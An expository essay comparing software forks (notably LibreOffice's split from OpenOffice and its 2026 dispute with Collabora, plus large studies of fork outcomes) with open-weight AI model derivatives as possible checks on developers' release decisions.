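# Software forks and open-weight model derivatives as checks on a developer's release decisions

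## What a fork, a model derivative and a release decision are

A software fork is an independent project that starts from a copy of another project's source code. Most forks occur in free software, where anyone who has a program may change it and publish the changed version without asking its owner. The office suite LibreOffice, for instance, began as a fork of OpenOffice. Forks take effort and often divide the people who worked on the original, and for many years programmers treated them as a last resort. They still valued the right to fork, because it limits what a project's owner can impose on everyone else.

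AI developers now publish open-weight models, which outsiders can copy in a similar way. Anyone may download and run such a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Open-weight models made up more than half of the foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) on the commercial market in 2025, according to *AI openness*, an article from the OECD's AI policy site. People who download one can alter it and publish the result. Supporters of open release often infer from this that model developers are under the same kind of restraint as software owners. That inference holds only if model derivatives and software forks are alike in the ways that produce the restraint.

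### Source code and the right to fork

Programmers write software as source code, instructions in a programming language that a person can read and edit. Computers usually run a translated version, and someone who has only that version can use the program but will find it very hard to change. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines source code as "the preferred form of the program for making changes in", so deliberately scrambled code does not count, even if a person could in principle read it.

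A program is free software, on this definition, if its users have four freedoms:

- to run the program for any purpose
- to study how it works and change it
- to pass on copies
- to publish their own changed versions

"Free" refers to liberty and has nothing to do with price. ("Open source" is a neighbouring term with a different philosophy behind it, though nearly all open source programs are also free software.)

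Some of the detailed licence conditions matter more for forking than the main freedoms do. People can publish a changed version without asking permission, paying or notifying anyone. The owner may require them to use another name and remove a logo, but may not revoke the licence or later add restrictions to it for people who have kept to its terms. An owner who holds the copyright can still relicense, which means putting future versions under stricter terms, but the versions already published keep the old terms and a fork can start from the latest of them.

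The GNU Project also says that the right to publish a changed version does not include a right to take part in someone else's project. A maintainer may reject every change a contributor sends, and the contributor's remedy is to start a separate project with a copy of the code.

### What counts as a fork

The usual definition comes from two software engineering researchers, Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*. They trace the word to an operating-system command, fork(), with which a running program makes a copy of itself; the two copies then run independently. A project counts as a fork if it has:

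1. a new project name
2. a branch of the software, that is, a separate line of development that starts from the existing code
3. a parallel infrastructure, such as its own website, mailing lists and system for tracking versions of the code
4. a new developer community, disjoint from the original one

Robles and González-Barahona used these criteria to exclude false cases. Wikipedia listed Wireshark as a fork of Ethereal, but the same community had only renamed its program after a trademark problem. Wikipedia also listed Gereqi, a multimedia program, as a fork of Amarok, but Gereqi was a clone, an imitation written from scratch in a different programming language without any of Amarok's code. The researchers also excluded mods, which are add-ons that need the original program to run.

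The requirement of a disjoint community is probably too strict if taken literally. *Forks*, part of Karl Fogel's *Producing OSS*, a handbook on running free software projects, describes developers who openly work on both sides after a split and try to keep the two versions compatible. The essential condition seems to be that the fork's developers no longer need the original leaders' consent.

That point also separates a fork from what most programmers now create with the "Fork" button on GitHub, the dominant site for hosting code. The button makes a copy of a project that stays connected to the original, or upstream, project. GitHub's *About forks* explains that contributors can make changes in their copy and propose them to the upstream's maintainers, who can merge them back. DeVault (2019), in *What is a fork, really, and how GitHub changed its meaning*, complains that programmers used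 to call such a copy a personal branch and kept "fork" for a schism. DeVault runs a competitor to GitHub, but the history is not disputed.

"Fork" can mean either a schism in a project or an everyday copy of its code. *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2020) calls the schism a "hard fork" and the everyday copy a "social fork". Fogel prefers "development fork" for the everyday copy and notes that some people use "social fork" for the schism. From here on, "fork" on its own means a hard fork. Making an everyday copy does not challenge the upstream project's maintainers, because they still decide which changes to accept.

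The boundary between ordinary copies and hard forks is not sharp in practice. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 18 maintainers of forks and upstream projects and found that many hard forks had grown slowly out of ordinary copies without anyone planning a split. Ordinary copies also preserve the code if an owner deletes a public project. According to GitHub's *Forks*, an active public copy then becomes the new upstream for the remaining ones.

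### Weights, fine-tuning and derivatives

An AI model is a network of many simple units in layers, and each weight is the strength of a connection between two of them. The model's behaviour comes from training and is not written line by line. During training, the developer runs enormous numbers of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time to reduce the errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a very large file of numbers with no instructions to read, so people change the model mostly by further calculation.

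Fine-tuning is the most familiar way to make a model derivative. It means training an existing model further on a comparatively small amount of data, such as a collection of radiological images, to make it better at a particular job. Because fine-tuning starts from finished weights, it requires neither the original training data nor the original budget.

A derivative is a model that someone makes by changing the weights of another model, called the base model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of developers who fine-tune, quantize or repackage base models for end users. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with less precision, so that the model fits on cheaper machines. Developers can also make a derivative by merging, which combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic. A model that borrows only another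 model's code or architecture (the arrangement of its units and layers) is not a derivative, because its weights come from a separate training run.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 derivatives of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Eighteen come directly from IBM's weights, of which five are fine-tuned and thirteen are quantized. The other 128 are derivatives of derivatives. People quantize a model to run it with fewer computing resources while keeping its behaviour as close to the original as they can. A long list of derivatives is therefore weak evidence that anyone disagreed with the developer.

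"Derivative" describes where a model's weights came from, while "fork" describes who is in charge of a project. One person can upload a compressed copy of Granite in an afternoon and never touch it again. That copy is a derivative, but it has no developer community and hardly any infrastructure of its own. A group that built a lasting, independent project on someone else's weights would come much closer to the four marks.

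### The seven release decisions

A release decision is a developer's choice of whether, when, in which versions and on what terms to publish a model, or whether to withdraw it or stop publishing. Developers have a good deal of discretion. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight models and their regulation, finds no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes such standards, with full release for models of acceptable risk, restricted or staged release for an intermediate group, and suspension for the rest. The proposal is voluntary, and Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind it, publishes open-weight models itself.

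The decisions on which outsiders might want a say are these:

1. Whether to publish the weights at all. Anthropic let customers send requests to its Claude 4 models over the internet but kept the weights to itself.
2. When to publish them. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only once it had completed its safety evaluations and preparations.
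3. Under what licence. Meta attached restrictive conditions to its Llama models, which is one reason why specialists usually do not call them open source.
4. In which versions. OpenAI published its gpt-oss model in a larger and a smaller size in August 2025, and could have published only one of them.
5. With what built-in behaviour. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a few remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.
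6. Whether to withdraw a model. A developer can ask hosting sites to take the files down, although people who have already downloaded them keep their copies.
7. Whether to publish successor models, meaning the newer and stronger models that replace the current one. By the account of Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI released no open-weight model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss.

The developer of a fully open model releases the training data and training code along with the weights. Most open-weight developers withhold the data and code, so outsiders who dislike a decision usually have the weights but little of what went into making them.

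Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A free software release is similarly permanent because the licence guarantees it, whereas released weights are permanent in practice because other people have copies, whatever the licence. Someone who holds a model under restrictive terms can still run it, but may break those terms by using or republishing it in a way the developer did not allow.

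### Three ways to check a decision

A check is a means by which outsiders can reverse a decision, make it ineffective or deter it. For example, if a bus company drops an evening route and passengers complain until it restores the service, they have reversed the decision. If the company refuses to restore it but residents run a minibus along the same road, they have made the decision ineffective, because nobody is stranded. If the company keeps the route because it expects that a rival would otherwise pick up its passengers, the prospect of that rival has deterred the decision.

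Deterrence is the hardest of these to observe, since a successful threat leaves no fork to count, yet much of the case for forking depends on it. Zhou and colleagues, drawing on earlier writing about open source, report that the threat of a fork alone can make project leaders attend to problems they would otherwise ignore. Fogel is more guarded, arguing that a bare threat persuades nobody because everyone on a project knows that a fork which attracts few developers is unlikely to last. A free licence protects people who want a fork badly enough and have the resources to carry it out. Where one company employs most of the developers, Fogel warns in Producing OSS, they are unlikely to join a fork that their employer opposes. Both accounts are based on experience rather than measurement.

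### The prediction under test

An article in Lawfare notes that Meta relies heavily on an analogy with open-source software to argue for openness, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has compared the company's Llama models to Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers and phones. Tse and colleagues also say open weights have the benefit of giving more people influence over how AI develops.

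If forking is easy and restrains software owners, then downloadable weights should restrain model developers. People who can copy a software project can leave without losing what they have built on it. An owner who knows this has a reason to keep them satisfied, and if the owner fails to, they carry on without the owner. Anyone can copy published weights too, so the same should follow for models. This prediction is clearest when applied separately to each release decision, because derivatives might defeat a developer's choice of built-in behaviour, for example, without affecting whether it publishes a successor.

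Critics usually raise two objections. First, they doubt that separate changes to the same weights combine as dependably as separate edits to the same source code, which programmers routinely merge. Second, they point out that fine-tuning requires compute, the processing power of specialised chips, and that the largest open-weight models need a substantial amount of it, whereas a programmer can edit source code on an ordinary laptop.

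## How LibreOffice split from OpenOffice, and the split of 2026

The prediction about model developers rests on the record of software forks, and LibreOffice is one of the strongest cases. Its founders left OpenOffice without the owner's consent in 2010, and within a year nearly all Linux distributions had switched to LibreOffice. A distribution packages the operating system with a selection of programs, so whoever assembles it decides which office suite its users get. In 2026 the foundation that runs LibreOffice removed the staff of its largest contributor from its membership, and that company now develops its own office suite.

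### Sun's control of OpenOffice

OpenOffice began as StarOffice, a proprietary suite from the German firm StarDivision. Sun Microsystems, an American computer company, bought StarDivision in 1999 for $73.5 million and opened the source code a year later under the name OpenOffice.org, according to the LibreOffice project's timeline. Sun still dominated the work after opening the code. *Long-Term Sustainability of Open Source Software Communities beyond a Fork* (Gamalielsson and Lundell, 2012) groups the project's commits (recorded changes to the shared code) by the committer's email domain. Its breakdown starts in 2007 and shows that one domain dominated until August 2010, used mostly by employees of Sun or of Oracle, which bought Sun.

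Sun also accepted code only from outside contributors who signed an agreement giving it joint ownership of the copyright. This let Sun sell volunteers' work inside its proprietary StarOffice, while any other company needed Sun's permission to do the same. A reader commenting under Corbet (2020), *Collabora Online moves out of The Document Foundation*, recalled resistance to copyright assignment as one of the catalysts for LibreOffice. That is one person's memory, but it is consistent with LibreOffice's policy of not asking contributors to assign copyright.

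Long before anyone planned a fork, programmers, many of them at the Linux company Novell, maintained Go-oo, a set of changes they applied to each official OpenOffice release. Several Linux distributions shipped the result in place of Sun's version. Go-oo still depended on Sun's releases, but it gave its maintainers years of practice at changing and shipping the whole suite. When the fork came, LibreOffice's developers added their new features to Go-oo's code rather than Sun's, according to Vignoli's *A brief history of LibreOffice*.

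### The split of 2010

Oracle announced in April 2009 that it would buy Sun. According to Italo Vignoli, who ran the fork's publicity and still speaks for its foundation, Oracle's only representative at the community's conference in Orvieto that November had no budget and talked vaguely about making money and changing the brand. Contributors had also been waiting for a promised foundation, independent of any vendor, to take over the project. *LibreOffice and Apache OpenOffice.org one year later* (Brockmeier 2011), published by the free software news site LWN, attributes the fork to impatience over that promise and to Oracle's inaction.

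In early 2010 active volunteers from the French and German language communities began to plan a fork with some independent developers and others from SUSE, a Linux company then owned by Novell. They held weekly conference calls but did not discuss the plan publicly. During the official conference in Budapest that summer, several leading figures met in a restaurant to settle the details of the new foundation. Three weeks later, on 28 September 2010, the group announced The Document Foundation and its office suite. They invited Oracle to join the foundation and donate the OpenOffice.org name. Until Oracle answered, they would call the suite LibreOffice, a name they had chosen only days earlier.

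Oracle kept the name. In October Louis Suarez-Potts told members of OpenOffice's community council who had joined the foundation that the two roles were incompatible and that they had to give up one. Oracle could enforce this because it controlled the council, along with the servers and the trademark. But it could not stop the people it forced out from developing the code elsewhere, and they were the ones best able to do so.

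Vignoli counts 80 new developers in LibreOffice's first two weeks, and takes this as an answer to sceptics who thought a fork could not survive on SUSE's and Red Hat's programmers alone. After six months, more than 150 new contributors had added code and more than 50 translators had joined. The first stable version came out on 25 January 2011, the same day as Oracle's OpenOffice 3.3. The next month, the foundation asked the public for the €50,000 it needed to incorporate in Germany, and more than 2,000 donors gave it in eight days.

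The foundation was not incorporated until February 2012. Its founders wanted contributors to be voting members, which German foundation law did not provide for, so they had to revise the statutes several times. They offered membership in return for work to prevent another company from controlling the project as Sun and Oracle had. In 2026, the foundation withdrew that membership from Collabora's staff.

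Gamalielsson and Lundell found that 148 people with 52 affiliations committed code in the 15 months before the fork, and 424 people with 194 affiliations did so in the 15 months after it. These figures probably overstate the growth in both people and affiliations. The study counted each email domain as an affiliation, even though a domain need not represent an organisation. LibreOffice also kept importing changes from OpenOffice, so some of the 424 may have been Oracle employees who never joined the fork. By Brockmeier's account, these imports made up about a quarter of the contributions to LibreOffice 3.4.2.

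In the same data, people who contributed only after the fork were 49% of all contributors since 2000 but made 2.5% of the commits, while the 102 people active both before and after it made 94%. Ten years of OpenOffice history account for much of those totals. Even so, keeping experienced developers looks at least as important to the fork as attracting new ones. Gamalielsson and Lundell saw no sign of stagnation and concluded that the community was sustainable, but cautioned that 15 months was a short time to judge by.

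In 2011 Oracle stopped developing OpenOffice, and on 1 June it proposed handing the project to the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts many free software projects. Apache also received the trademark. The fork had given users a maintained version to move to when Oracle neglected the suite, but it never reversed any of Oracle's decisions or regained the OpenOffice name.

### Two projects from one code base

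After the move to Apache, the two projects had a common ancestor but incompatible licences. Apache's licence is permissive, so anyone may put the code into software under other terms if they keep the required notices. LibreOffice uses copyleft licences, which require people who distribute changed versions to pass on the same freedoms, and Apache does not accept source code under such licences into its releases. Code could therefore move from OpenOffice to LibreOffice but not back, and readers of Slashdot (2015) cited this as a reason to prefer LibreOffice.

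LibreOffice's developers used this freedom selectively. A reader commenting on *Development activity in LibreOffice and OpenOffice* (2015) checked 50 OpenOffice commits and found that LibreOffice had taken 28% unchanged, made 42% of the changes differently and skipped the other 30%. The sample is small, and LibreOffice may have made some of the 42% independently. The sidebar that appeared in LibreOffice 4.1 is a clearer example of borrowing, because it came from code that IBM had contributed to OpenOffice. Any company that paid for work on OpenOffice was in effect paying for work on LibreOffice too, and it got nothing in return from LibreOffice's larger team.

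The Apache project started slowly. Brockmeier reported in September 2011 that it had made no releases and added no committers (people with permission to change the code). Rob Weir, who worked on the project, replied in the article's comments that it had added 16. Another commenter answered that only five people had changed the code since its import, making 71 commits, while LibreOffice had 1,392 commits from 69 people in the previous 30 days.

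Three and a half years later, Corbet (2015), in LWN's *Weekly Edition for March 26, 2015*, counted 381 sets of changes to OpenOffice by 16 developers over one year, compared with 22,134 to LibreOffice by 268 developers. OpenOffice had made two releases in that time, one of them minor, while LibreOffice generally made at least one a month. Four IBM employees made about 60% of the changes to OpenOffice, and IBM was already losing interest.

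Without IBM, the project could barely maintain what it had. Byfield's *Apache OpenOffice: Not Dead Yet* describes a security hole that stayed open for about a year and a nine-month search for a release manager. The article *Apache OpenOffice* on Kris Yotam's wiki reports that the project's chair opened a discussion about closing it down in September 2016, and that average downloads fell from just under 148,000 a day in 2013 to about 50,000 in 2019 and 2020.

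OpenOffice still exists, but its December 2024 report to the board of the Apache Software Foundation describes activity as low. The July 2025 report lists the same 141 committers and 28 management committee members as the December one. These totals count people who have the right to change the code, whether or not they do. The foundation's release plan for version 4.1.16 continues a series that began in April 2014 and includes no press release. Meeker, in *The Schisms of Open/Libre/Only Office*, writes that the story ended with "a foundation holding a brand nobody wanted to develop". At the start of 2026, OpenOffice was still well known, but its software was old and new development took place in LibreOffice.

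### Paying for LibreOffice

LibreOffice no longer had a single owner, but it still needed companies to pay its programmers. In 2013 Collabora, a British company, took over SUSE's LibreOffice business and the team behind it, and promised to contribute all its improvements back. Collabora earns its money from support contracts and its own versions of the suite, which became harder to sell as the free version improved.

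The conflict first became acute over LibreOffice Online, which lets several people edit a document on a server. Collabora estimated that it did about 95% of the development. The foundation published only the source code, so organisations that wanted a ready-to-run service had a reason to pay for one. Corbet reported in 2020 that some of the foundation's members, staff and directors wanted to give away a finished product under the LibreOffice name. Collabora did not want to compete with a free version of its own work, so it moved development to Collabora Online, a project it hosted and controlled. The foundation froze its version in 2022 and revived it shortly before the dispute of 2026, and Collabora counted the revival among its grievances.

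The foundation, meanwhile, received more than €1,976,000 in donations in 2025, according to the ledgers cited in *Digging into drama at The Document Foundation* (Brockmeier, 2026). It spent about €590,000 on freelancers and about €500,000 on employees' salaries and taxes. Some of the staff were programmers hired to do development work, which made the foundation less dependent on Collabora than it had once been. Vignoli wrote in April 2026 that the foundation had been preparing for Collabora's departure by hiring.

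### The removals of April 2026

Members elect the foundation's board of seven directors, and the board decides how to spend the donations. To become members, contributors must show more than three months of work for the project, and they must apply again every year. A separate elected committee approves the applications. On 1 April 2026 Collabora announced that this committee had removed all Collabora staff and partners from membership, more than thirty people. By Collabora's count, which leaves out release engineers, they included seven of the ten most prolific committers of all time (Collabora's *TDF ejects its core developers*). Over the previous year 47 Collabora employees had written 43% of the patches, and eight developers on the foundation's staff had written 37%. The people removed could still contribute code, but they could no longer vote or stand for election.

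The foundation traced its reasons to decisions by earlier boards. It had awarded development contracts to companies with representatives on the board, and it had let companies use the LibreOffice trademark for free to sell the suite through Apple's and Microsoft's app stores. At the end of 2021 and in early 2022, three directors worked for these companies, two of them for Collabora. The foundation's lawyers later judged these decisions incorrect under non-profit law. Losing non-profit status could bring tax bills and penalties large enough to threaten the foundation's survival. Vignoli says that an audit in 2023 raised concerns, another in 2024 confirmed them, and a third went well because the foundation had taken restrictive measures, including removing Collabora's employees.

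The removals relied on bylaws the board adopted in January 2026, which require members to resign if their employer is involved in a legal claim with the foundation. Anyone who refuses can lose membership and may not reapply for at least three years. The vote was five to one, and the foundation did not count the vote of the deputy chair, Simon Phipps, saying he had attached a condition to it. There was no lawsuit at the time of the removals, only consultations between the two sides' lawyers. An election for a new board should have begun in October 2025, but the membership committee had not started one, and the directors' term ran out in February.

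Collabora rejected nearly all of this. It said that the directors had acted in good faith on the legal advice of the day, and that the advice on selling through app stores was now the opposite. It had signed the free trademark licence because the foundation asked it to, and had donated more than 15% of its app-store income. Michael Meeks, who leads Collabora's office software business and was one of the three directors, had written in 2023 that the company bid for about 24 of the foundation's contracts and won about seven, and that its directors took no part in those decisions. It had been more than two years since a Collabora employee sat on the board. Collabora also said that the audit that supposedly required the removals had finished the year before without mentioning them.

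Outsiders cannot settle the argument over the audits, because the foundation has not published them or named the auditors. According to an email that a former director shared on the project's forum, the 2023 report put the misuse of funds at €20,599.62. Meeks says the latest audit confirms no misuse.

Conflicts of interest among directors are a legitimate concern, but the foundation could have addressed them by barring companies' employees from the board or from decisions about contracts. Most of the thirty people removed had only worked for the same company as a former director. Vignoli defended the wider measure by arguing that a foundation even partly governed by its largest commercial contributor is a subsidiary. Brockmeier calls that view unusual, since many free software foundations give seats to their biggest contributors, and says it is unclear whether the foundation needed to go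 so far. Thorsten Behrens, another of the three directors and now a Collabora employee, calls the removals a power grab by an unpopular board before an election. He has an obvious interest in the dispute, but his charge is harder to dismiss because the election was overdue.

### After the second split

Collabora left much as the founders had left Oracle, taking a copy of the code. It moved its branch of LibreOffice to its own code review system and announced a smaller, simpler office suite with a web-based interface. It said it would still send changes to LibreOffice "where that makes sense", but saw little point in investing heavily in a project that shut it out of decisions. Collabora Office 26.04, an open source suite built on LibreOffice, came out on 2 July 2026. Hall (2026), in *Collabora Office 26.04 Takes On Open Source's Office Disrupter Wannabes*, found it stable and somewhat faster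 than LibreOffice. Upadhyay, writing on Collabora's site, counted 321 commits by 37 contributors to the company's project in one week around the release.

LibreOffice also continued, and version 26.8 passed 9.4 million downloads in its first eight weeks, according to Saunders (2026) in *LibreOffice project and community recap*. In November the project published two maintenance updates and a test version of its next major release, and the foundation received a record of more than 1,000 donations in a single day. Saunders lists no board election among that month's events.

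The split shows more clearly in who writes the code. Vignoli (2026), in *State of the Project*, gives the latest figures, which stand here beside the earlier counts by Brockmeier and Corbet:

| Period | Main sources of changes to LibreOffice |
|---|---|
| Version 3.4.2, 2011 | SUSE about 25%, code from OpenOffice about 25%, Red Hat about 20%, people outside the big vendors about 25% |
| Year to March 2015 | Red Hat 38%, Collabora 30%, unknown affiliation 23%, no affiliation 7% |
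| Year to April 2026 | Collabora 43%, foundation staff 37% |
| Year to September 2026 | Foundation staff 41%, seven companies together 37%, volunteers 22% |

Collabora alone wrote more in the year to April than seven companies together wrote in the year to September. The removals came halfway through the later period, so the companies' present share is probably lower still. The 41% comes from eleven people on the foundation's payroll. In a post for the project's sixteenth anniversary, Vignoli praises a structure in which no single company can control the community. Collabora responds to such claims by saying that the foundation has become a "staff-controlled collective". Both descriptions fit the figures, and neither resembles the broad community of volunteers that the founders announced in 2010, though the 228 volunteers in the latest year made up more than three quarters of all developers.

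Copying the code was the easy part of both departures. The 2010 fork also depended on programmers whom SUSE and Red Hat already paid, and on distributions that could switch their users to it. It had to build recognition for a new name, while Apache kept the well-known OpenOffice name but lost the developers. Collabora had an easier start in 2026 because it already had a paid team, its own brand and customers. A volunteer who objected to the removals could copy the same code but would have none of these advantages.

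The founders set up the foundation so that contributors would govern the project and no owner could overrule them. The foundation still had to decide who counted as a contributor in good standing, and in 2026 a board whose term had expired defended one such decision against many of the people who had done the most work. Leaving gave Collabora control of its own product but did not restore its developers' votes, and the prospect of losing those developers did not deter the foundation.

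## What happens to forks: two large counts

LibreOffice is only one fork, and it is well known because it succeeded. Two studies looked at what happened to large numbers of forks. Robles and González-Barahona followed 220 forks that Wikipedia mentioned in 2011, and Zhou and colleagues identified 15,306 hard forks among the 47 million copies of projects that GitHub recorded in 2019. Their survival figures differ greatly, mostly because they drew their forks from such different sources. Both found that forks seldom rejoin the projects they left.

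### The 220 forks on Wikipedia

In August 2011 Robles and González-Barahona searched the English Wikipedia for "software fork" and found 235 candidates in the 1,500 pages that came up. They removed clones, renamed projects and similar cases, which left 220. They assumed that a fork is significant if Wikipedia mentions it, and checked this against the first 300 Google results for the same phrase, which added no new forks. They then searched the projects' websites for the date, reason and outcome of each fork, covering five to eight forks an hour.

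The researchers found a reason for nine forks in ten. The largest group, 60 forks, began for technical reasons, typically because the original project's leaders would not accept a feature. Another 44 continued a project whose owner had stopped work on it or seemed about to. In 29 cases, developers wanted leaders who listened more to the community.

They classified the forks' outcomes with a scheme adapted from David A. Wheeler, a writer on open source who had guessed that most forks die. Their table covers 218 of the 220 forks. The right-hand column below leaves out the 44 forks of discontinued projects.

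| Outcome | All forks (218) | Without the 44 (174) |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects continued | 95 (43.6%) | 95 (54.6%) |
| Only the original ended | 65 (29.8%) | 21 (12.1%) |
| Only the fork ended | 30 (13.8%) | 30 (17.2%) |
| Both ended | 19 (8.7%) | 19 (10.9%) |
| The fork merged back | 7 (3.2%) | 7 (4.0%) |
| Other | 2 (0.9%) | 2 (1.1%) |

The middle column includes forks that took over abandoned projects and so had no competitor, which is why it doesn't refute Wheeler even though originals end more than twice as often as forks there. Among the remaining cases, 21 originals and 30 forks ended, so the fork was somewhat more likely to lose. (Zhou and colleagues swap the 29.8% and the 13.8% when they summarise this study.) Robles and González-Barahona still thought the forks had done well, given that they start with a new name and an established competitor. They explain this by saying that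 developers know the odds and fork only when they expect to succeed.

The study's main weakness is that its list of forks comes from Wikipedia. Editors there write about a fork once it has users, so failed revivals had little chance of being included. All 44 forks of discontinued projects on the list survived, which is hard to believe as a general rule. Zhou and colleagues, who did not depend on Wikipedia, found that 420 of 1,052 attempts to revive a dead project lasted no more than two quarters. The study's conclusion that forking ensures a program's survival relies on this skewed list.

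The survival test was also easy to pass, because any project with some activity since mid-2010 counted as alive. OpenOffice would pass a similar test today. Most of the forks were young, with about 20 a year on the list from 2003 onwards, and many of those had had little time to fail.

### Cases behind the categories

The BSD systems, a family of free operating systems, are the standard example of projects that continued side by side. FreeBSD and NetBSD both grew out of 386BSD in 1993, and OpenBSD later split from NetBSD after one developer fell out with the rest of NetBSD's core team. Zhou and colleagues treat the BSD systems as exceptional because both communities have stayed healthy in few other well-known splits. The 43.6% figure is consistent with this, because a project can be active without being healthy.

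X.Org replaced XFree86, the program it was forked from, which nearly every Linux system used to draw windows on the screen until 2004. XFree86's leaders then adopted a licence that the main Linux distributions considered incompatible with the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence. Internet News' *With Release, X.Org Seals Fate of XFree86* quotes Debian's project leader as saying that XFree86's members had also refused to change how they worked, and that most vendors gave up on them when the licence changed. The X.Org Foundation built its first release on the last XFree86 code under the old terms. Its announcement, *X.Org Foundation releases X Window System X11R6.7* (2004), lists people from HP, Red Hat, SUSE and Sun on its interim board. Virtually all operating systems that need such a program now use X.Org's, and XFree86 has been inactive since 2009, according to the freedesktop.org glossary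 entry *XFree86*.

Xouvert, an earlier fork of XFree86, had no such backing. Its founders announced it in August 2003 and promised releases for October and the following April, but never made one. In April 2004 a reader commenting under X.Org's announcement said Xouvert had been idle since converting its version control system. Both forks had the right to copy the same program, and they did so within a year of each other.

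Libav, a fork of FFmpeg, ended while the original project continued. In 2011 some developers of FFmpeg, a widely used set of audio and video tools, left to start Libav, and the distributions Debian and Ubuntu switched to it. FFmpeg kept importing Libav's changes while adding its own. Debian returned to FFmpeg in 2015, and Libav's developers later stopped work. Robles and González-Barahona did their count in August 2011, when both projects were active.

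The best-known fork to merge back is EGCS, which came from GCC, the GNU Project's compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run). In *A new project to merge the existing GCC forks* (Henkel-Wallace, 1997), the founders complained that the Free Software Foundation, the GNU Project's parent body, wanted stability above all, and that years of outside work had never got into the official version. But they kept assigning the copyright in their code to the foundation. One of the developers recalled that they had taken care to work "in a way that would prevent a permanent fork" (Sourceware, 2000). According to GCC's own history, the two sides negotiated behind the scenes for a long time before EGCS became the official GCC in April 1999.

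Linux's C library, which most programs on the system rely on, shows what can happen without that care. Linux developers had forked glibc, the GNU Project's C library. The GNU maintainers then improved their version enough to win the users back, and Linux dropped its own. The GNU Project could not adopt the Linux developers' improvements because it keeps strict copyright records and nobody could establish who had written the code. Robles and González-Barahona discuss the case under merging, although the fork's code never went back. They add that few forks merge at all and even fewer combine their source code.

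### The 15,306 hard forks on GitHub

Zhou and colleagues wrote a classifier, a program that sorts hard forks from GitHub's ordinary copies. It first kept any copy that showed at least one of five signs of independence:

- the words "fork of" in its description
- at least three proposed changes from people other than its owner
- at least 100 commits of its own
- more than a year between its first and last commit
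- a name clearly different from the original's

This produced 63,314 candidates. The program then discarded coursework and document collections, copies with no commits of their own, and copies with fewer than three stars, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them. It also discarded copies whose owner had written more than 30% of the original project's changes and copies from which the original had accepted 30% or more of the commits, because these looked like the working copies of people who still belonged to the original project.

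The researchers checked a random 300 of the 15,306 hard forks by hand and judged 14 to be mistakes, so about 95% of the program's picks were correct. The number of hard forks it missed is unknown. The researchers could find only three established hard forks with both sides on GitHub to test it on. It detected all three, but they considered that too few to conclude anything from. By design, the program could not detect a fork whose original is hosted elsewhere, or one that began when someone copied the files into a new project without using GitHub's fork button, so most of the famous older splits are missing.

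Zhou and colleagues compared each fork's commits over time with the original's to see what became of the fork. In the table, "exchange" means that the original merged at least one of the fork's commits or that the fork took in at least one of the original's later commits.

| What happened | Forks | Some exchange | No exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork of a dead project, active for more than two quarters | 632 | – | – |
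| Fork of a dead project, active for two quarters or less | 420 | – | – |
| Fork of an active project, both stayed active | 723 | 161 | 562 |
| Fork of an active project, fork outlived the original | 7,280 | 967 | 6,313 |
| Fork of an active project, fork did not outlive the original | 6,251 | 1,349 | 4,902 |

About 9% of the forks coexisted with the original or revived a dead project. Another 47.6% outlived an original that was active when they began, and 43.6% died, including the failed revivals. Coincidentally, both projects survived in 43.6% of the pairs in the Wikipedia study.

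Forks of active projects are the fairest group to compare. Both sides continued in about 55% of such cases on Wikipedia's list and 5% on GitHub. Differences between the lists explain much of this gap. A fork needed only three stars to enter the GitHub count, so many pairs probably consist of one person's small project and another person's version of it, and either can stop when its owner loses interest. This also limits what the 47.6% can show. The original may have stopped for reasons unrelated to the fork, and because the table has no row for pairs in which both have stopped, some of the "surviving" forks may have stopped too. Recent forks have also had less time to fail than old ones, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

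### Most forks never exchange code with the original

Of the 14,254 hard forks whose original project was active, 11,777 (83%) never exchanged a commit with the original in either direction. Zhou and colleagues report that 16.18% exchanged commits, but they divide by all 15,306 hard forks, including those whose original was already dead. Among forks with an active original, the share is 17.4%. Only 922 of these forks (6.5%) got any of their own commits into the original.

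The 83% is probably somewhat too high. Developers often "squash" a contribution, combining its commits into a single new one when they merge it, and the researchers' method can miss these merges. The classifier had also removed the copies that sent the most code back.

A study that used a different method suggests that the error is not large. In *Reuse and maintenance practices among divergent forks in three software ecosystems*, Businge, Openja and colleagues (2022) counted a fork only if it and the original had separate entries in an app store or a package registry (a catalogue from which programmers install ready-made components). They also looked for squashed commits and for single commits that developers had copied across. JavaScript packages were by far the largest group, with 10,357 pairs. The fork had pulled in changes directly from the original in 11% of these pairs, and the original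 had merged a proposal from the fork in 7%, so more than four fifths had done neither.

Exchanging work with the original does not seem to help a fork last, either. Of the forks that never exchanged anything, 58% outlived the original or stayed active beside it, compared with 46% of those that did. The difference may only reflect that a dying project has few new commits to take, but these figures don't support the idea that a fork needs its original's continuing work.

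The maintainers Zhou and colleagues interviewed would often have liked more contact. Several said they hoped to merge back one day but had no plans to, and others were interested in the original's changes but had not looked at them for a long time. Once two versions have diverged, each change takes more work to carry over, and few people have time to follow another project's commits. In *Variant Forks* (2022), Businge, Zerouali and colleagues surveyed 105 maintainers of forks that were active alongside their originals. In 72% of cases, nobody from the original had helped to maintain the fork in its first six months, and about half of the maintainers said the two sides had never discussed the project's direction.

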